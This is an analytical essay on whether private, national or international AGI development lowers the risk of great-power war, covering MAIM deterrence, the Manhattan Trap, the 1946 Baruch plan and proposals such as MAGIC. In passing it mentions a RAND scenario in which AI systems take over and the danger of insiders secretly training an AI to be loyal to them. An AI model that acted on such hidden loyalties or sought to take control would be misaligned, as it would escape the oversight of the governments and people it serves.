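For MAIM to work, rivals have to notice a project, recognise in time that it is dangerous, and be able to disable it without starting a war. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to maintain these conditions deliberately. Governments would tell each other which actions would provoke which kind of sabotage, build data centres far from cities, and use inspections to distinguish destabilising projects from consumer services. They would also agree not to fortify their sites, following the model of the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that each stayed vulnerable to the other. Hendrycks and colleagues think fortification would be impractical in any case, because an underground data centre could take three to five times as long to build and saboteurs could strike during construction.

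Wildeford and Delaney object that a nuclear launch is unmistakable, whereas AI improves in small steps, none of which clearly justifies an attack. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) identifies a related assumption, that rivals can watch for some level of progress and intervene before anyone builds an AI smarter than humans. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a recursion would probably take months or years to produce superintelligence, leaving rivals time to act. They add that vague threats can deter, since no rival has used a cyberattack to take down the American power grid, even though Washington has never said exactly what would provoke a nuclear response. They accept that a state might attack too early on poor intelligence, but blame that danger on the race to superintelligence rather than on MAIM.

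Delaney puts numbers on the theory, assuming that the United States is ahead:

- There is a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence.
- If so, there is a 60 per cent chance that Chinese attacks would delay American AI by at least six months.
- If that happened, there is a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down to avoid a world war.

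Multiplying these probabilities gives about a 25 per cent chance that MAIM works as intended. They also imply a chance of about 17 per cent (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China attacks effectively and the United States does not back down, the outcome most likely to lead to a great-power war. These are one analyst's guesses, but even someone who finds MAIM fairly plausible should notice that this outcome is about two-thirds as likely as success.

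### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman begin with two assumptions made by people who want a state race: superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and governments are rational and informed enough to know this. If both are true, China has as much reason to fear an American project as Americans have to fear a Chinese one. China might attack data centres and chip factories before the project finished, hoping to keep the war limited, or try to steal the model weights, which would let it keep up and erase the American lead. Security good enough to prevent the theft would give China a stronger reason to attack. Tight security also tends to gather the work in one place, which makes a single strike more effective.

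They see three ways for a state to race without a serious risk of war, but reject all three. Its rivals might not understand what superintelligence means, but then there would be no need to race them. It might hide the project, but construction, power use and supply chains would probably reveal it. Or its rivals might believe they could still win, but that would require a race so close that nobody could spare time for safety. They cite a war game in which the states that fell behind regularly entered direct military conflict. A state that avoided war could still lose control of the AI, or find that the few people who commanded it had gained unchecked power at home.

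The two authors conclude that each state would rather hold back as long as the other does too, a situation known as a trust dilemma. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Read in the usual way, their printed table swaps the 2 and the 0, which would make holding back the best choice in every case, but their text rules that out.) Let q be the probability that the other state holds back. Holding back is then worth 10q, and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q), or 1 + q. Holding back is better when

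q > 1/9,

so a state needs to be only about 11 per cent sure of its rival. If mutual restraint were worth 3 instead of 10, it would need to be more than 50 per cent sure. The worse the race looks compared with restraint, the less trust a deal requires, which is why Katzke and Futerman think that imperfect inspections could be enough.

This is a strong argument against a declared state race but a much weaker one for private development, because a rival that fears superintelligence can spy on a company or attack it just as it could a government laboratory. The paper calls for an agreement not to build superintelligence at all. It argues that states could verify this agreement because a superintelligence project would look different from civilian AI and would not yet be part of the economy. Private development makes both conditions harder to meet, since the company that hopes to build superintelligence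 may also serve millions of ordinary customers. The paper predicts that the largest data centres would stand out anyway, but concedes that control would become harder if developers could spread training across many smaller sites.

### One target or many

Private companies offer a less obvious target only if they spread their work over enough sites that no single attack could stop it, but they have good commercial reasons to build enormous data centres instead. Hendrycks and Khoja write that frontier development needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings too large and hot to put underground easily. Companies may also depend on the same fragile chip supply. However, Wildeford and Delaney point out that developers could move training after an attack or divide it between sites, and an attacker who had to hit several companies would need a much bigger operation.

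Anyone who makes this argument cannot also rely on MAIM, which requires AI projects to stay easy to sabotage. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) explains that if they became very hard to sabotage, rivals could be left with no threat except missiles, "resulting in a dangerously unstable situation".

Destroying a data centre leaves the victim's nuclear forces intact, so the attacker still risks retaliation. Leaving data centres exposed is therefore less reckless than leaving a nuclear deterrent exposed, though it still gives a frightened rival a chance to attack. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, favour making the AI ecosystem more resilient, whatever course AGI takes. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* also favours resilience, together with mutual restraint and assurance, over threats of preventive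 attack. Which approach is safer probably depends on what the rival fears. Dispersing the industry may discourage sabotage by a rival that expects only to fall somewhat behind, but it may lead one that expects to lose its independence to plan a larger attack.

### What rivals can see and buy

Commercial release can calm a rival if companies put out their best models soon after building them and the rival is allowed to use them. The rival can then test what the other side has, which eases the problem of private information, and it falls less far behind. But a government that controls release can take this benefit away without owning the companies. The Commerce Department's order barred foreigners from Anthropic's two best models, and OpenAI at first offered GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had approved. Commercial release also doesn't reveal the activity that would worry a rival most,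 because AI systems could be automating research inside a company for months before the results reached a product.

A defender of private development could reply that rivals will find out anyway. Hendrycks and colleagues write that an undisclosed flaw in Slack or the iPhone would be enough to spy on most AI companies. In 2025, Wildeford and Delaney thought China could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to. For people who prefer MAIM to an American race, Delaney suggests stopping short of the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals can see more and have less need for missile strikes.

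This reply depends on theft, rather than trade, to reassure rivals. If poor security reassures them, a state project with poor security would do so just as well, and the original Manhattan Project did leak to the Soviet Union. Stealing a model also may not resolve the uncertainty that matters in a crisis, because a government can know exactly what an AI system does in tests and still misjudge what it would do for an army.

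### Foreign customers and several owners

The commercial argument holds only if companies have something to lose from a confrontation with the particular rival and their government listens to them. The history of commerce and war offers evidence on whether governments do listen. The companies' interests are themselves mixed. Rendall and colleagues report that in August 2026 Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, stressed the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". A company that sells to its own military may even gain from tension.

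Executives can want to beat Chinese companies without wanting a war. One who favours export controls may still dread a blockade of Taiwan, which makes much of the world's supply of advanced chips. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that leaders growing rich from AI will see more to gain from economic interdependence and détente. Their hope depends on AI's benefits spreading through the economy, which could happen under several forms of ownership.

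The last argument is that private development increases the number of people a leader would have to persuade. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* tentatively concludes that merging the West's projects into one would be bad because it would concentrate power. This concern also applies to war, although it is not specific to it. A president who needs the agreement of several companies may have to act more slowly, which leaves time for second thoughts. This requires that the companies be able to refuse and that no single company's agreement be enough.

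The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic suggests that the Pentagon may well need only one willing supplier, because it could look for a more compliant company. Anthropic's power to withhold its next model would matter in a rivalry lasting years, but in a two-week crisis the military would use the models it already had.

Keeping several companies also divides the available computing power among them. Forethought explains that a single project could combine it, which might give the United States a bigger lead and more time to slow down later, when the most dangerous systems were close. But China might also speed up in response, and it is not obvious which effect would be larger.

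## The argument that a state programme lowers the danger

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an influential early case for state control in June 2024. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he predicted that the American government would have some kind of AGI project under way by 2027 or 2028. He wrote that leaving superintelligence to a start-up would be like letting Uber improvise the atomic bomb. He calls the government project a forecast rather than a recommendation, but much of the chapter explains why he thinks private companies would do the job worse.

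### What a government could do that companies cannot

Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to be, at least at first, the most powerful weapon any military has. He wants it controlled by the same elected officials, courts and generals who control the rest of the arsenal, rather than by "random CEOs". This could help in a crisis, because a rival that detected an alarming cyber operation would have one government to question and hold responsible. If several companies held the technology, the rival would also have to wonder whether an executive or an unvetted employee had acted alone. Fewer unexplained actions should lower p in the first-strike model.

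Aschenbrenner doubts that any private company could keep its model weights from Chinese intelligence once stealing them became China's top priority. A government could vet and monitor researchers, move them into secure buildings and guard the data centres. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) describes how exposed data centres are. Harris and Harris, who run the security consultancy Gladstone AI, toured one worth about $2 billion with former special forces operators in November 2024. One operator thought he could destroy a key component for under $20,000, and the site's security chief said repairs would take at least six months.

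Harris and Harris want defences good enough that a successful attack would reveal the attacker, so that the United States could credibly threaten to retaliate, though they do not expect anyone to build an impenetrable site. Cheap, untraceable sabotage is tempting in a crisis, but less so when the saboteur expects to be identified and risks retaliation.

A single programme could also slow down more easily. If a company delays a training run for three months to check a worrying result, a competitor may overtake it. Aschenbrenner wants the United States to be able to "spend some of our lead" on safety, which competing American laboratories could do only by agreeing to wait together.

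Finally, a government can bargain with other governments. Aschenbrenner proposes a close alliance of democracies, modelled on the secret wartime agreement between Roosevelt and Churchill to pool their work on the atomic bomb. The alliance would offer other countries, including some that are not democracies, a share in the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and a promise not to use it offensively against them, in return for giving up their own superintelligence projects. No company could make that promise on its country's behalf, but whether a government could make it about systems that companies own is a separate question.

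This argument assumes that the state would follow careful procedures under pressure, and there are reasons to doubt that. The Commerce Department shut down two Anthropic models within about a day of the first warning, before anyone had settled who should check such warnings. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND exercises in which participants advised the American government on how to respond to the arrival of AGI. Participants who thought AGI gave an advantage to whoever got it first wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's usual processes. The people most afraid of losing a race might therefore be the first to abandon the safeguards that make state command attractive.

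### What the proposals would change

Aschenbrenner's project would leave a large role for companies. He imagines the leading laboratories merging more or less voluntarily, Congress paying trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred core researchers moving to a secure location. The companies might deal with the Pentagon much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do. He points out that American firms that make parts for nuclear weapons are not allowed to possess a finished one, so his plan would give companies an unusually large role in building something so dangerous.

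Little of this has happened. Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, found that by May 2026 there had been no merger, Congress had not provided trillions of dollars, and no coalition of democracies had formed. The US government had even loosened its export controls. The deadline has not passed, however, and that June the government gained considerable power over releases without any merger.

In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission made an AGI programme the first of its 32 recommendations to Congress. According to the trade publication MeriTalk, the programme would be "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commission wanted Congress to let the government sign multiyear contracts, and wanted the Pentagon to give the work a "DX rating", the highest priority for defence orders. These measures would pay companies and give them priority for supplies, but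 would not by themselves give the government custody of any model, despite the commission's comparison with the Manhattan Project.

Harris and Harris spent a year on their plan and interviewed more than 100 specialists. They think the Department of Energy would probably have to oversee the project because it has experience with supercomputers, secure sites and nuclear materials. But most of the specialists they asked, including some government officials, thought the government would run such a project badly from day to day. Harris and Harris therefore propose a partnership in which the laboratories do the research, investors earn returns from models that are safe to sell, and officials supervise security, control of the AI and the chain of command.

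The Cairo Review reads the mention of nationalization in Senator Blackburn's draft bill as contingency planning. It lists events that could bring Washington closer to using such powers, including a model with plainly dangerous abilities, a major training run that regulators discover too late, and a Chinese breakthrough. A takeover after one of these events could come in the middle of an international crisis. Aschenbrenner argues that if a government project is coming anyway, it should start early, because a couple of years' preparation would leave time to secure the laboratories and find competent people to run them.

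Some support for nationalization has nothing to do with foreign rivals. Fortune (2026) reports that Alex Karp, chief executive of the defence software company Palantir, said in June 2026 that he had been telling other technology leaders for six months "we're going to be nationalized". He complained about companies that blame AI for lay-offs to lift their share price. Public anger over lay-offs blamed on AI helps plans like Senator Sanders's. But these plans would not necessarily improve crisis stability, because a government could own half of every AI company and still leave them all racing.

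### Control in order to win and control in order to restrain

The commission wants a programme so that the United States gets AGI first. Harris and Harris want the same for superintelligence. Under their plan, the United States would first delay China's progress, using some of its security agencies' most powerful capabilities, and then protect its own laboratories from theft. It would push ahead only once they were secure, because any earlier American advance might help China as much as America.

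Harris and Harris write that the race "could escalate without limit across all warfighting domains", possibly to nuclear war, though they think mutual sabotage is more likely. But they argue that the present course is dangerous too. Some of the security specialists they interviewed, including former NSA officers, thought the most likely outcome was that a foreign power would steal an American company's weights and sabotage its data centres just as the company approached superintelligence.

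That is a good reason to protect the companies, but it doesn't show that this programme would make war less likely. The plan adds American operations against Chinese AI to the Chinese operations it already predicts. Its justification for the extra risk is that a superintelligence under Xi Jinping would be far worse. Someone could agree with that and still conclude that the programme makes escalation more likely.

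State control aimed at restraint would be narrower than a state programme. The agreement not to build superintelligence that Katzke and Futerman propose, for example, would require each government to be able to stop its own companies. To do so, a government must know about every large training run and have the legal power to halt it. It does not need to own the companies, hold the weights or control military use, and it could apply this power to five private companies as well as to one national laboratory. Merging the companies might make inspection easier, but it would also bring together the researchers and computing power that a later government would need to race.

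Aschenbrenner falls between these camps, since he wants to win a lead and then use part of it to slow down. Harris and Harris also leave some room for restraint. They reject any deal that depends on trusting China, but they want the programme to develop chips that could be used to verify whether a country was keeping an agreement. They also hope that better intelligence on Chinese progress would give Washington the option of not building superintelligence.

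### What a cautious programme would contain

The most detailed design for a programme that could stop itself comes from Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, who takes no position on whether the United States should have one. She assumes that the government has brought AGI development under its direct control. It might do this through the Defense Production Act, by claiming so much computing power that nobody else could train a frontier model, though lawyers dispute whether the Act allows this. She then proposes seven safety features:

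- **Reporting.** Technical teams would report to the leadership at regular intervals, whenever the effective computing power behind a model rose by a set amount, and whenever a model showed an ability on a list of dangerous ones. Staff could also send emergency warnings and formal dissents.
- **Pauses.** Both technical staff and leaders could trigger an emergency halt. At fixed checkpoints, work would stop unless the team could make a positive case that continuing was safe.
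- **An expert board.** Congress would give a board of technical experts the legal power to refuse major steps, such as training a new model.
- **Independent checks.** Internal auditors would examine how the project managed its risks, and a separate team would estimate the chance of catastrophe at each checkpoint.
- **A geopolitics division.** Its staff would follow rivals' progress and prepare for events such as a military threat, the theft of weights or an attempt by insiders to seize power.
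- **Verification research.** Engineers would develop ways to check compliance with an international agreement, perhaps through controls built into AI chips.
- **Limits on automated research.** The board would decide how much authority AI systems could have over the development of their successors.

Hastings-Woodhouse borrows the idea for emergency warnings from CRITIC, a system that American agencies have used since 1959 to send urgent intelligence to the president. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time a critical message took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. A similar system could alert leaders to a model's dangerous behaviour before a rival noticed it and drew its own conclusions.

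The expert board is harder to get right. It would need the power to stop the project even when the president believed China was about to win, and Congress would have to grant that power in advance. Washington acquired its influence over AI releases in 2026 without a new law, which is not an encouraging precedent. Hastings-Woodhouse also wants the project's leaders to remain willing to abandon the race if they cannot make the AI safe.

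They would also need a plan for success. Hastings-Woodhouse asks them to work out how the United States could use a decisive advantage without resorting to violence, provoking retaliation or ending its adversaries' sovereignty. She admits this may be impossible, in which case she would favour diplomacy over the race. The difficulty is the commitment problem from Fearon's account of war, since a rival would have to believe, before the shift in power, that America would still respect its independence afterwards.

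### Whether centralising lengthens the American lead

America's room to slow down depends on the size of its lead, and pooling American computing power might not increase that lead. In their Forethought analysis, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson list several things that could cancel the gain. A central project would probably be more bureaucratic and might produce fewer new ideas. China might merge its own projects, perhaps more efficiently than America, or try to hold America back, for instance by blockading Taiwan.

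A state programme could easily lengthen or shorten the American lead, as some invented figures show. Suppose American companies would reach a dangerous level of AI in 24 months and Chinese companies in 30, a lead of six months. Combining the American companies' computing power brings their date forward to 20 months. If nothing changes in China, the lead grows to ten months, and the programme can use some of that time for safety work. If China responds with its own merger and reaches that level in 25 months, the lead shrinks to five months, and both countries get there sooner than they would have otherwise. If bureaucracy then delayed the American programme by three months, the lead would fall to two.

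Forethought's best guess is that centralising would intensify the race, though it says this could be wrong if China lacked the chips to speed up much. It also raises the political objection that the leaders of an American programme built to beat China might find it harder to pause at the crucial moment, even with a longer lead. This objection applies directly to Aschenbrenner's plan.

Ending competition between American companies is a more certain benefit, but perhaps a smaller one than it looks. Teams inside one project can race each other too. Regulation could also slow several companies at once, and competition gives companies some reason to examine each other's systems and publish safety research. Aschenbrenner replies that regulation would be too slow for an intelligence explosion, when he expects the situation to change every week. If he is right about the speed, the case for one decision-maker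 is much stronger, but a rival would also have only weeks to decide how to respond.

### Better locks and heavier attacks

Forethought expects a single project to be harder to steal from, all else being equal. It would have fewer security systems that could fail, more money to spend on each and better access to government protection. But it would also be a more valuable target, and might attract more serious attacks before its defences were ready.

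Suppose, again with invented figures, that each spying attempt has a 30 per cent chance of success against a company and a 10 per cent chance against the state programme, and that attempts are independent. Two attempts on the company have a 51 per cent chance of at least one success. Six attempts on the state programme have a 47 per cent chance, and seven have a 52 per cent chance. The programme is therefore safer even if it attracts three times as many attempts as the company, but not if it attracts three and a half times as many.

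The extra protection would probably work better against small states and criminals than against China, which has the means to keep trying and would have a stronger motive. Forethought concludes that a merger might do more to stop dangerous AI from spreading widely than to stop Beijing from getting it. The government could also achieve good security without a merger, by protecting several companies directly or by requiring them to meet strict standards at their own expense.

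State ownership would not quickly make the equipment secure either. Harris and Harris report that one Taiwanese company makes about 70 per cent of the world's baseboard management controllers, small chips that monitor a server and keep working when it is off. Anyone who tampered with those chips could get inside a well-guarded data centre. Many transformers and cooling parts come from China, and moving production to America or its allies would take years. The intelligence specialists Harris and Harris consulted thought the links between distant sites would be too vulnerable for training one model across them, so the programme might have to concentrate its computing in one region.

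The risk of war depends more on the kind of attack than on the number of attacks. Theft can go unnoticed for years, whereas a missile strike requires an immediate response. Better security could therefore raise that risk by pushing a frightened rival towards open attack, as Katzke and Futerman warned. Making attacks traceable should deter some of them, but it could also make the rest more likely to escalate, because the victim would know whom to strike back at and would be under pressure to do so.

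### Why Forethought leans against a merger

Forethought calls the overall effect of centralising AI development very unclear and warns against being confident that it would be good. It leans against centralising, mainly because a single project would have no Western competitor with the expertise to expose wrongdoing. The project would also work closely with the government and have less reason to sell its best systems to the public. A small group could use it to seize power, perhaps by secretly training the AI to be loyal to them. Rules could reduce this danger, but Forethought doubts that they would hold once the project was powerful enough to ignore them.

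The risk of war plays only a small part in this conclusion. Forethought judges a merger by its effects on who develops AGI first, how widely dangerous technology spreads, whether humans lose control of AI and how concentrated power becomes. It considers Chinese attacks mostly because they could slow the project or help China catch up. Someone who cared only about avoiding war could accept the whole argument about coups and still favour a merger, if they thought a rival would find one accountable government easier to deal with.

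Forethought also thinks that getting a good version of either arrangement matters more than which one is chosen. One compromise would have a central project train and test the basic models, then share slightly less advanced versions with private companies to adapt and sell. Another would keep several developers but require a central body to approve each model that is much more capable than earlier ones. This second option would let the government slow or stop development without running its own laboratory, which is most of what advocates of restraint need.

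### RAND's scenarios

The RAND report *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025) describes eight possible futures that differ in how centralised AGI development is and who gains from it.

| Who develops AGI | United States gains | Its adversaries gain | Both lose power | Development stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several actors in a close race | A coalition of democracies leads | "Cold War 2" | "The Wild Frontier", where AGI spreads everywhere | "The Corked Bottle", a treaty after an accident |
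| One leading actor | "The New '90s" | "Authoritarian Advantage", with China dominant | "The AGI Coup", where AI systems take over | "Mushroom Cloud Computing", a war |

In these scenarios, "centralised" development means that one actor is ahead, whoever owns its laboratories. The war's place in the centralised row therefore doesn't count against a state programme. In the war scenario, China fears permanent decline because of America's growing lead and its restrictions on advanced chips, much as Japan feared economic strangulation before Pearl Harbor. American companies could produce that lead as easily as a government laboratory could. China's motive for war is preventive, and it would weaken if the United States could convincingly promise not to exploit its advantage.

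A close race has its own dangers. In "Cold War 2", the United States and China stay roughly equal, neither dares to slow down, and drones, submarines and cyber weapons create many chances for miscalculation. "The New '90s" comes closest to what supporters of a state programme want. Washington takes direct control of AI development because the technology favours attackers, and America's rivals fall more than a year behind. The scenario ends well partly because Pavel and colleagues assume the rivals are too weak to challenge American leadership. If China refused to accept such a position, the same American lead could end in the war scenario.

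These futures were chosen for their impact rather than their likelihood and are not predictions, so counting them does not show which arrangement is safer. The 26 interviews with experts addressed ownership more directly. Interviewers asked what would happen if the private sector led AGI development while Washington struggled to understand it, and what would happen if the government took over. The published summary does not compare the answers, but it reports the experts' repeated view that neither states nor companies could govern AGI well alone.

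## The argument for a programme shared between states

Private control and state control both carry the danger that only one country will have superintelligence. If a rival would escalate because it fears being shut out, giving it a share of the technology should remove its reason to fight.

The earlier example of the declining state shows how this could work. Suppose joint ownership of AI kept that state's chance of winning a war at 50 per cent instead of letting it fall. War would then be worth 4 to it in any year, so its rival could keep the peace by giving it 0.4 units a year, which is also worth 4 in total. The rival would have a reason to continue because the other state's threat of war would never weaken. But the weaker state would need real possession of the technology. If the stronger state could withdraw access at any time, the weaker one would be declining as before.

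### The American plan of 1946

The United States once offered to share a technology of this importance, nuclear technology, while it was the only country that had it. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) recounts that in July 1944, before the bomb existed, the Danish physicist Niels Bohr warned President Roosevelt of a coming arms race and proposed international control. In December 1945 Stalin agreed to a United Nations commission on atomic energy, and the State Department then asked a group of consultants led by J. Robert Oppenheimer, a leading physicist on the bomb project, to work out a policy. Their *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, finished in March 1946, is usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, after Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, who oversaw the work.

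The consultants first tried to design a system of inspection, but concluded unanimously that inspection alone could not work. Producing atomic power involves much of the same activity as producing bombs, so inspectors would have to judge what a country intended. A single uranium enrichment plant in national hands would need about 300 inspectors, who would have to check individual people as well as instruments and accounts. Few good scientists would want such a dreary job, and the inspectors would know less than anyone trying to deceive them. Suspicion would also grow, since a country that distrusted its neighbours would have a strong reason to start a secret programme.

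The consultants therefore proposed to take the dangerous work away from states. An international Atomic Development Authority would control uranium mining, enrichment and the reactors that make plutonium, and only the authority could do research on atomic explosives. Countries and private companies could still run research reactors and some power stations under licence. Inspectors would no longer have to prove anyone's intentions, because if a country opened its own uranium mine, the mine itself would be a "red light", or warning sign.

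The line between dangerous and safe work would move as science advanced, so the consultants wanted the authority to do its own research and keep redrawing the line. They made at least one mistake when they drew it themselves, because their plan relied on "denatured" nuclear fuel that bomb-makers could not readily use. Zaidi and Dafoe say such fuel is not technically possible.

The United States would hand over its plants and knowledge in stages, and would continue its own atomic programme until the authority existed. The consultants argued that the American monopoly could not last, and expected the situation to change profoundly within five to twenty years. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, less than three and a half years after they made this argument.

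### Why the talks failed

Bernard Baruch, the financier who represented the United States on the UN commission, presented a tougher version on June 14. *The Baruch Plan* (1946) kept the international authority but added "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators. The UN Charter allowed any of the five great powers to veto such a punishment, but Baruch insisted that no country should be able to use its veto to protect itself after breaking the agreement. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had only once the system of control was working.

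Zaidi and Dafoe describe two other changes Baruch made. He gave private industry a larger role in mining and refining, and he wanted the process to begin with a survey of Soviet resources. The survey would have revealed Soviet secrets before the United States gave up much, and the United States could have withdrawn halfway through with little loss.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Countries would ban atomic weapons at once and destroy existing ones within three months of the treaty taking effect. A UN committee would check compliance, but the great powers would keep their vetoes and each country would punish violations under its own laws.

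On December 30 the commission adopted a report based on Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, according to a newspaper story in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. The report still had to go to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto it.

The dispute over who should go first was a commitment problem. The United States could not destroy its bombs without trusting the Soviet Union not to build any in secret, and the Soviet Union could not let in the surveyors without exposing itself while America still had the bomb. The American lead made this harder to solve, because it gave the United States more to lose and the Soviet Union a reason to catch up before agreeing to anything. The veto mattered less than the time Baruch spent on it suggests. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that the only real penalty for a great power would have been war,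 which could happen with or without a vote.

The two governments may not have wanted a deal very much. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, by the middle of 1946 American officials were negotiating only for propaganda, and the Soviet side wanted to embarrass the United States and learn about its bomb. Soviet documents in the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* collection show that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the talks closely without necessarily believing that an agreement was possible or desirable. Both countries worked on their bombs throughout. So nobody really tested whether international ownership could work, but the talks do show how hard it is for the leading country to make an offer that its rival will believe.

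### Four designs for AI

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) is the oldest and most inclusive of the recent proposals. It would give a single institution the sole right to develop advanced AI. Any country could join, the United States and China might sponsor it together, and it could be based somewhere neutral, such as Singapore. Members would ban large training runs at home and make cloud companies enforce the ban. The proposal's main aim is to stop humans losing control of AI. It gives no voting rule and sets aside the question of whether governments would agree to it.

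The philosopher William MacAskill makes a much more detailed proposal in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). His model is Intelsat, the international organisation that built the global satellite communications network. Intelsat's members voted in proportion to how much they used the system, and a private American company, COMSAT, managed it for the first 15 years, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*. The founders of MacAskill's project would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, along with the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are important to the supply of chips. China could join later by buying shares, and MacAskill leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make China more likely to do so.

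Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a partnership between the United States, its democratic allies and companies such as Nvidia, Microsoft and Anthropic. He compares it to the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies help to pay for an American-led project. He would exclude China, as he considers a joint project with it neither feasible nor desirable, partly because of the risk of espionage.

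*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) recommends a joint project to "bridge powers", countries with AI talent and computing power but not enough to keep up alone. The plan leaves out both superpowers. The United States has about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15 per cent and the European Union 5 per cent. The project is meant to free its members from dependence on American or Chinese AI, and the blueprint contains little about preventing a war between the two countries.

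| Plan | China's place | Ownership and sites | Who decides | Private companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Can join as a full member | One international body, probably on one neutral site | Not specified | May not train advanced AI, but may build narrow systems |
| Intelsat for AGI | Can join, but not as a founder | Shareholders own it; half the computing power is in the United States and half in other founding countries | The United States has 52 per cent of the votes; major decisions need two-thirds of the votes and two-thirds of the founders | Develop the AI under contract; can buy shares but get no votes |
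| Allied partnership | Excluded | Governments and companies invest; the computing clusters are in the United States | The US government, after consulting the others | Partners that share the costs and profits |
| Bridge-power partnership | Excluded, like the United States | Members pool resources at a few core sites | Appointed managers, overseen by member states | Get access to shared models and build products on them |

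### A project without China

Belfield makes the most direct argument that an allied project would reduce the risk of war. He compares private, national and allied projects on seven qualities, and ranks the allied project as the most peaceful, followed by private companies and then the national project. He argues that an adversary might fear that one national leader could secretly decide to launch a surprise attack with advanced AI. This would be harder if the leader first had to persuade allies and companies. A joint project would also have to tell its members about planned training runs, and could share some of that information with its adversary.

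If China believed this, p in the first-strike model should fall. But an allied project could strengthen China's motive for preventive attack. Belfield expects the allies to have a clear lead over any Chinese project because they make nearly all the most advanced chips. He would also keep the export controls that hold China back. To Beijing, the allied project might look like an American state programme with more money, more engineers and a better supply of chips.

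The allies would also have little power to restrain Washington. Belfield expects the US government to make the decisions and to notify or consult the others, who could complain or leave, but leaving would not stop a model already running on American soil.

Under the Intelsat plan, deploying a model counts as a major decision, so Washington would need the agreement of at least five of the other eight founders. This check is stronger, but Chinese leaders would still have to believe that countries such as Britain, Japan and Australia would refuse an American request in an emergency. MacAskill himself lists racing or conflict as a possible result of leaving China out.

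He also offers countries that stay outside cheap access to the project's AI, a share of its profits and a promise that members will not use AI to violate their sovereignty, if they stop training frontier models. If they refuse, they lose all AI-related trade. For China, the sovereignty promise would raise the commitment problem again. Cutting off trade might also produce the fear of economic strangulation that drives China to war in one of RAND's scenarios.

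A bridge-power project would at least keep the most advanced AI from belonging only to the superpowers. It would also give Washington and Beijing a third programme to watch. Abecassis and colleagues expect the project to strengthen its members' military capabilities, and much of the computing power they hope it will pool is in Europe. Beijing might well count it as part of the American side for these reasons. Washington would have some influence over the project because it would depend on American chips.

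### A project with China

MacAskill's plan would give China a vote but no real power to block decisions. The founders would hold 67 per cent of the shares, slightly more than the two-thirds they need for major decisions. China and all the other countries outside the founding group could together hold at most 33 per cent. The United States, with 52 per cent, could block any decision. China would be in much the same position as the Soviet Union under Baruch's plan, subject to rules that others could enforce over its objections.

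A project that treated China as an equal would need a way to detect secret rivals. An international monopoly would help, as the consultants hoped one would in 1946, because any large training run outside it would break the rules whatever its purpose. But a uranium mine has few other uses, while data-centre chips can train a forbidden model one month and serve ordinary customers the next. Zaidi and Dafoe note that nuclear activity is easier to verify than AI, and that AI is already spread across the economy in private hands.

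It is also difficult to say how large a training run should be before it counts as dangerous. Size is usually measured by the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. Hausenloy and colleagues suggested a limit of 10²⁴ in 2023, although by Belfield's estimate OpenAI's GPT-4 had already used 20 times that. MacAskill's limit is 10²⁷, a thousand times higher than theirs. Hausenloy and colleagues expected the limit would have to fall over time, because developers keep finding ways to train capable models with less computing. They accepted that it might eventually stop being a useful way to identify the most powerful models.

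Another danger is that a country joins, learns what it can and leaves when it thinks it can win alone. MAGIC would divide its scientists into separate groups and forbid them to do similar work after they left. These rules might bind the scientists, but they would not stop a government from withdrawing and putting them to work at home. If every member received all the research, no country would leave with a head start, but leaks would be more likely, and Hausenloy and colleagues would restrict the most advanced research to a smaller group.

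### If a member seizes the weights

The consultants of 1946 thought a country might one day seize the international plants on its own soil, and did not think a UN guard could stop it. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* recommends spreading the plants and stockpiles around the world, so that if one country seized its share, the others would have similar facilities within their own borders. The seizure would be an obvious warning, and the country would need another year or more to make enough bombs to affect a war. Baruch thought it might make its first bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret.

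With AI, most of that year disappears. A government that takes over a data centre where a model is already running can start using the model the same day. It may not need soldiers, because an insider could copy the weights and leave the originals in place. The other members might not notice the theft, or might suspect one that never happened.

A shared project could include both the United States and China and keep its only copy of the weights in a third country, such as Singapore. If a crisis then began over Taiwan, Singapore could not protect the site against either of them. Whichever country seized the weights first would have the best AI in the world and could deny it to the other. Each would therefore have a strong reason to raid the site, or to destroy it if it expected the other to get there first.

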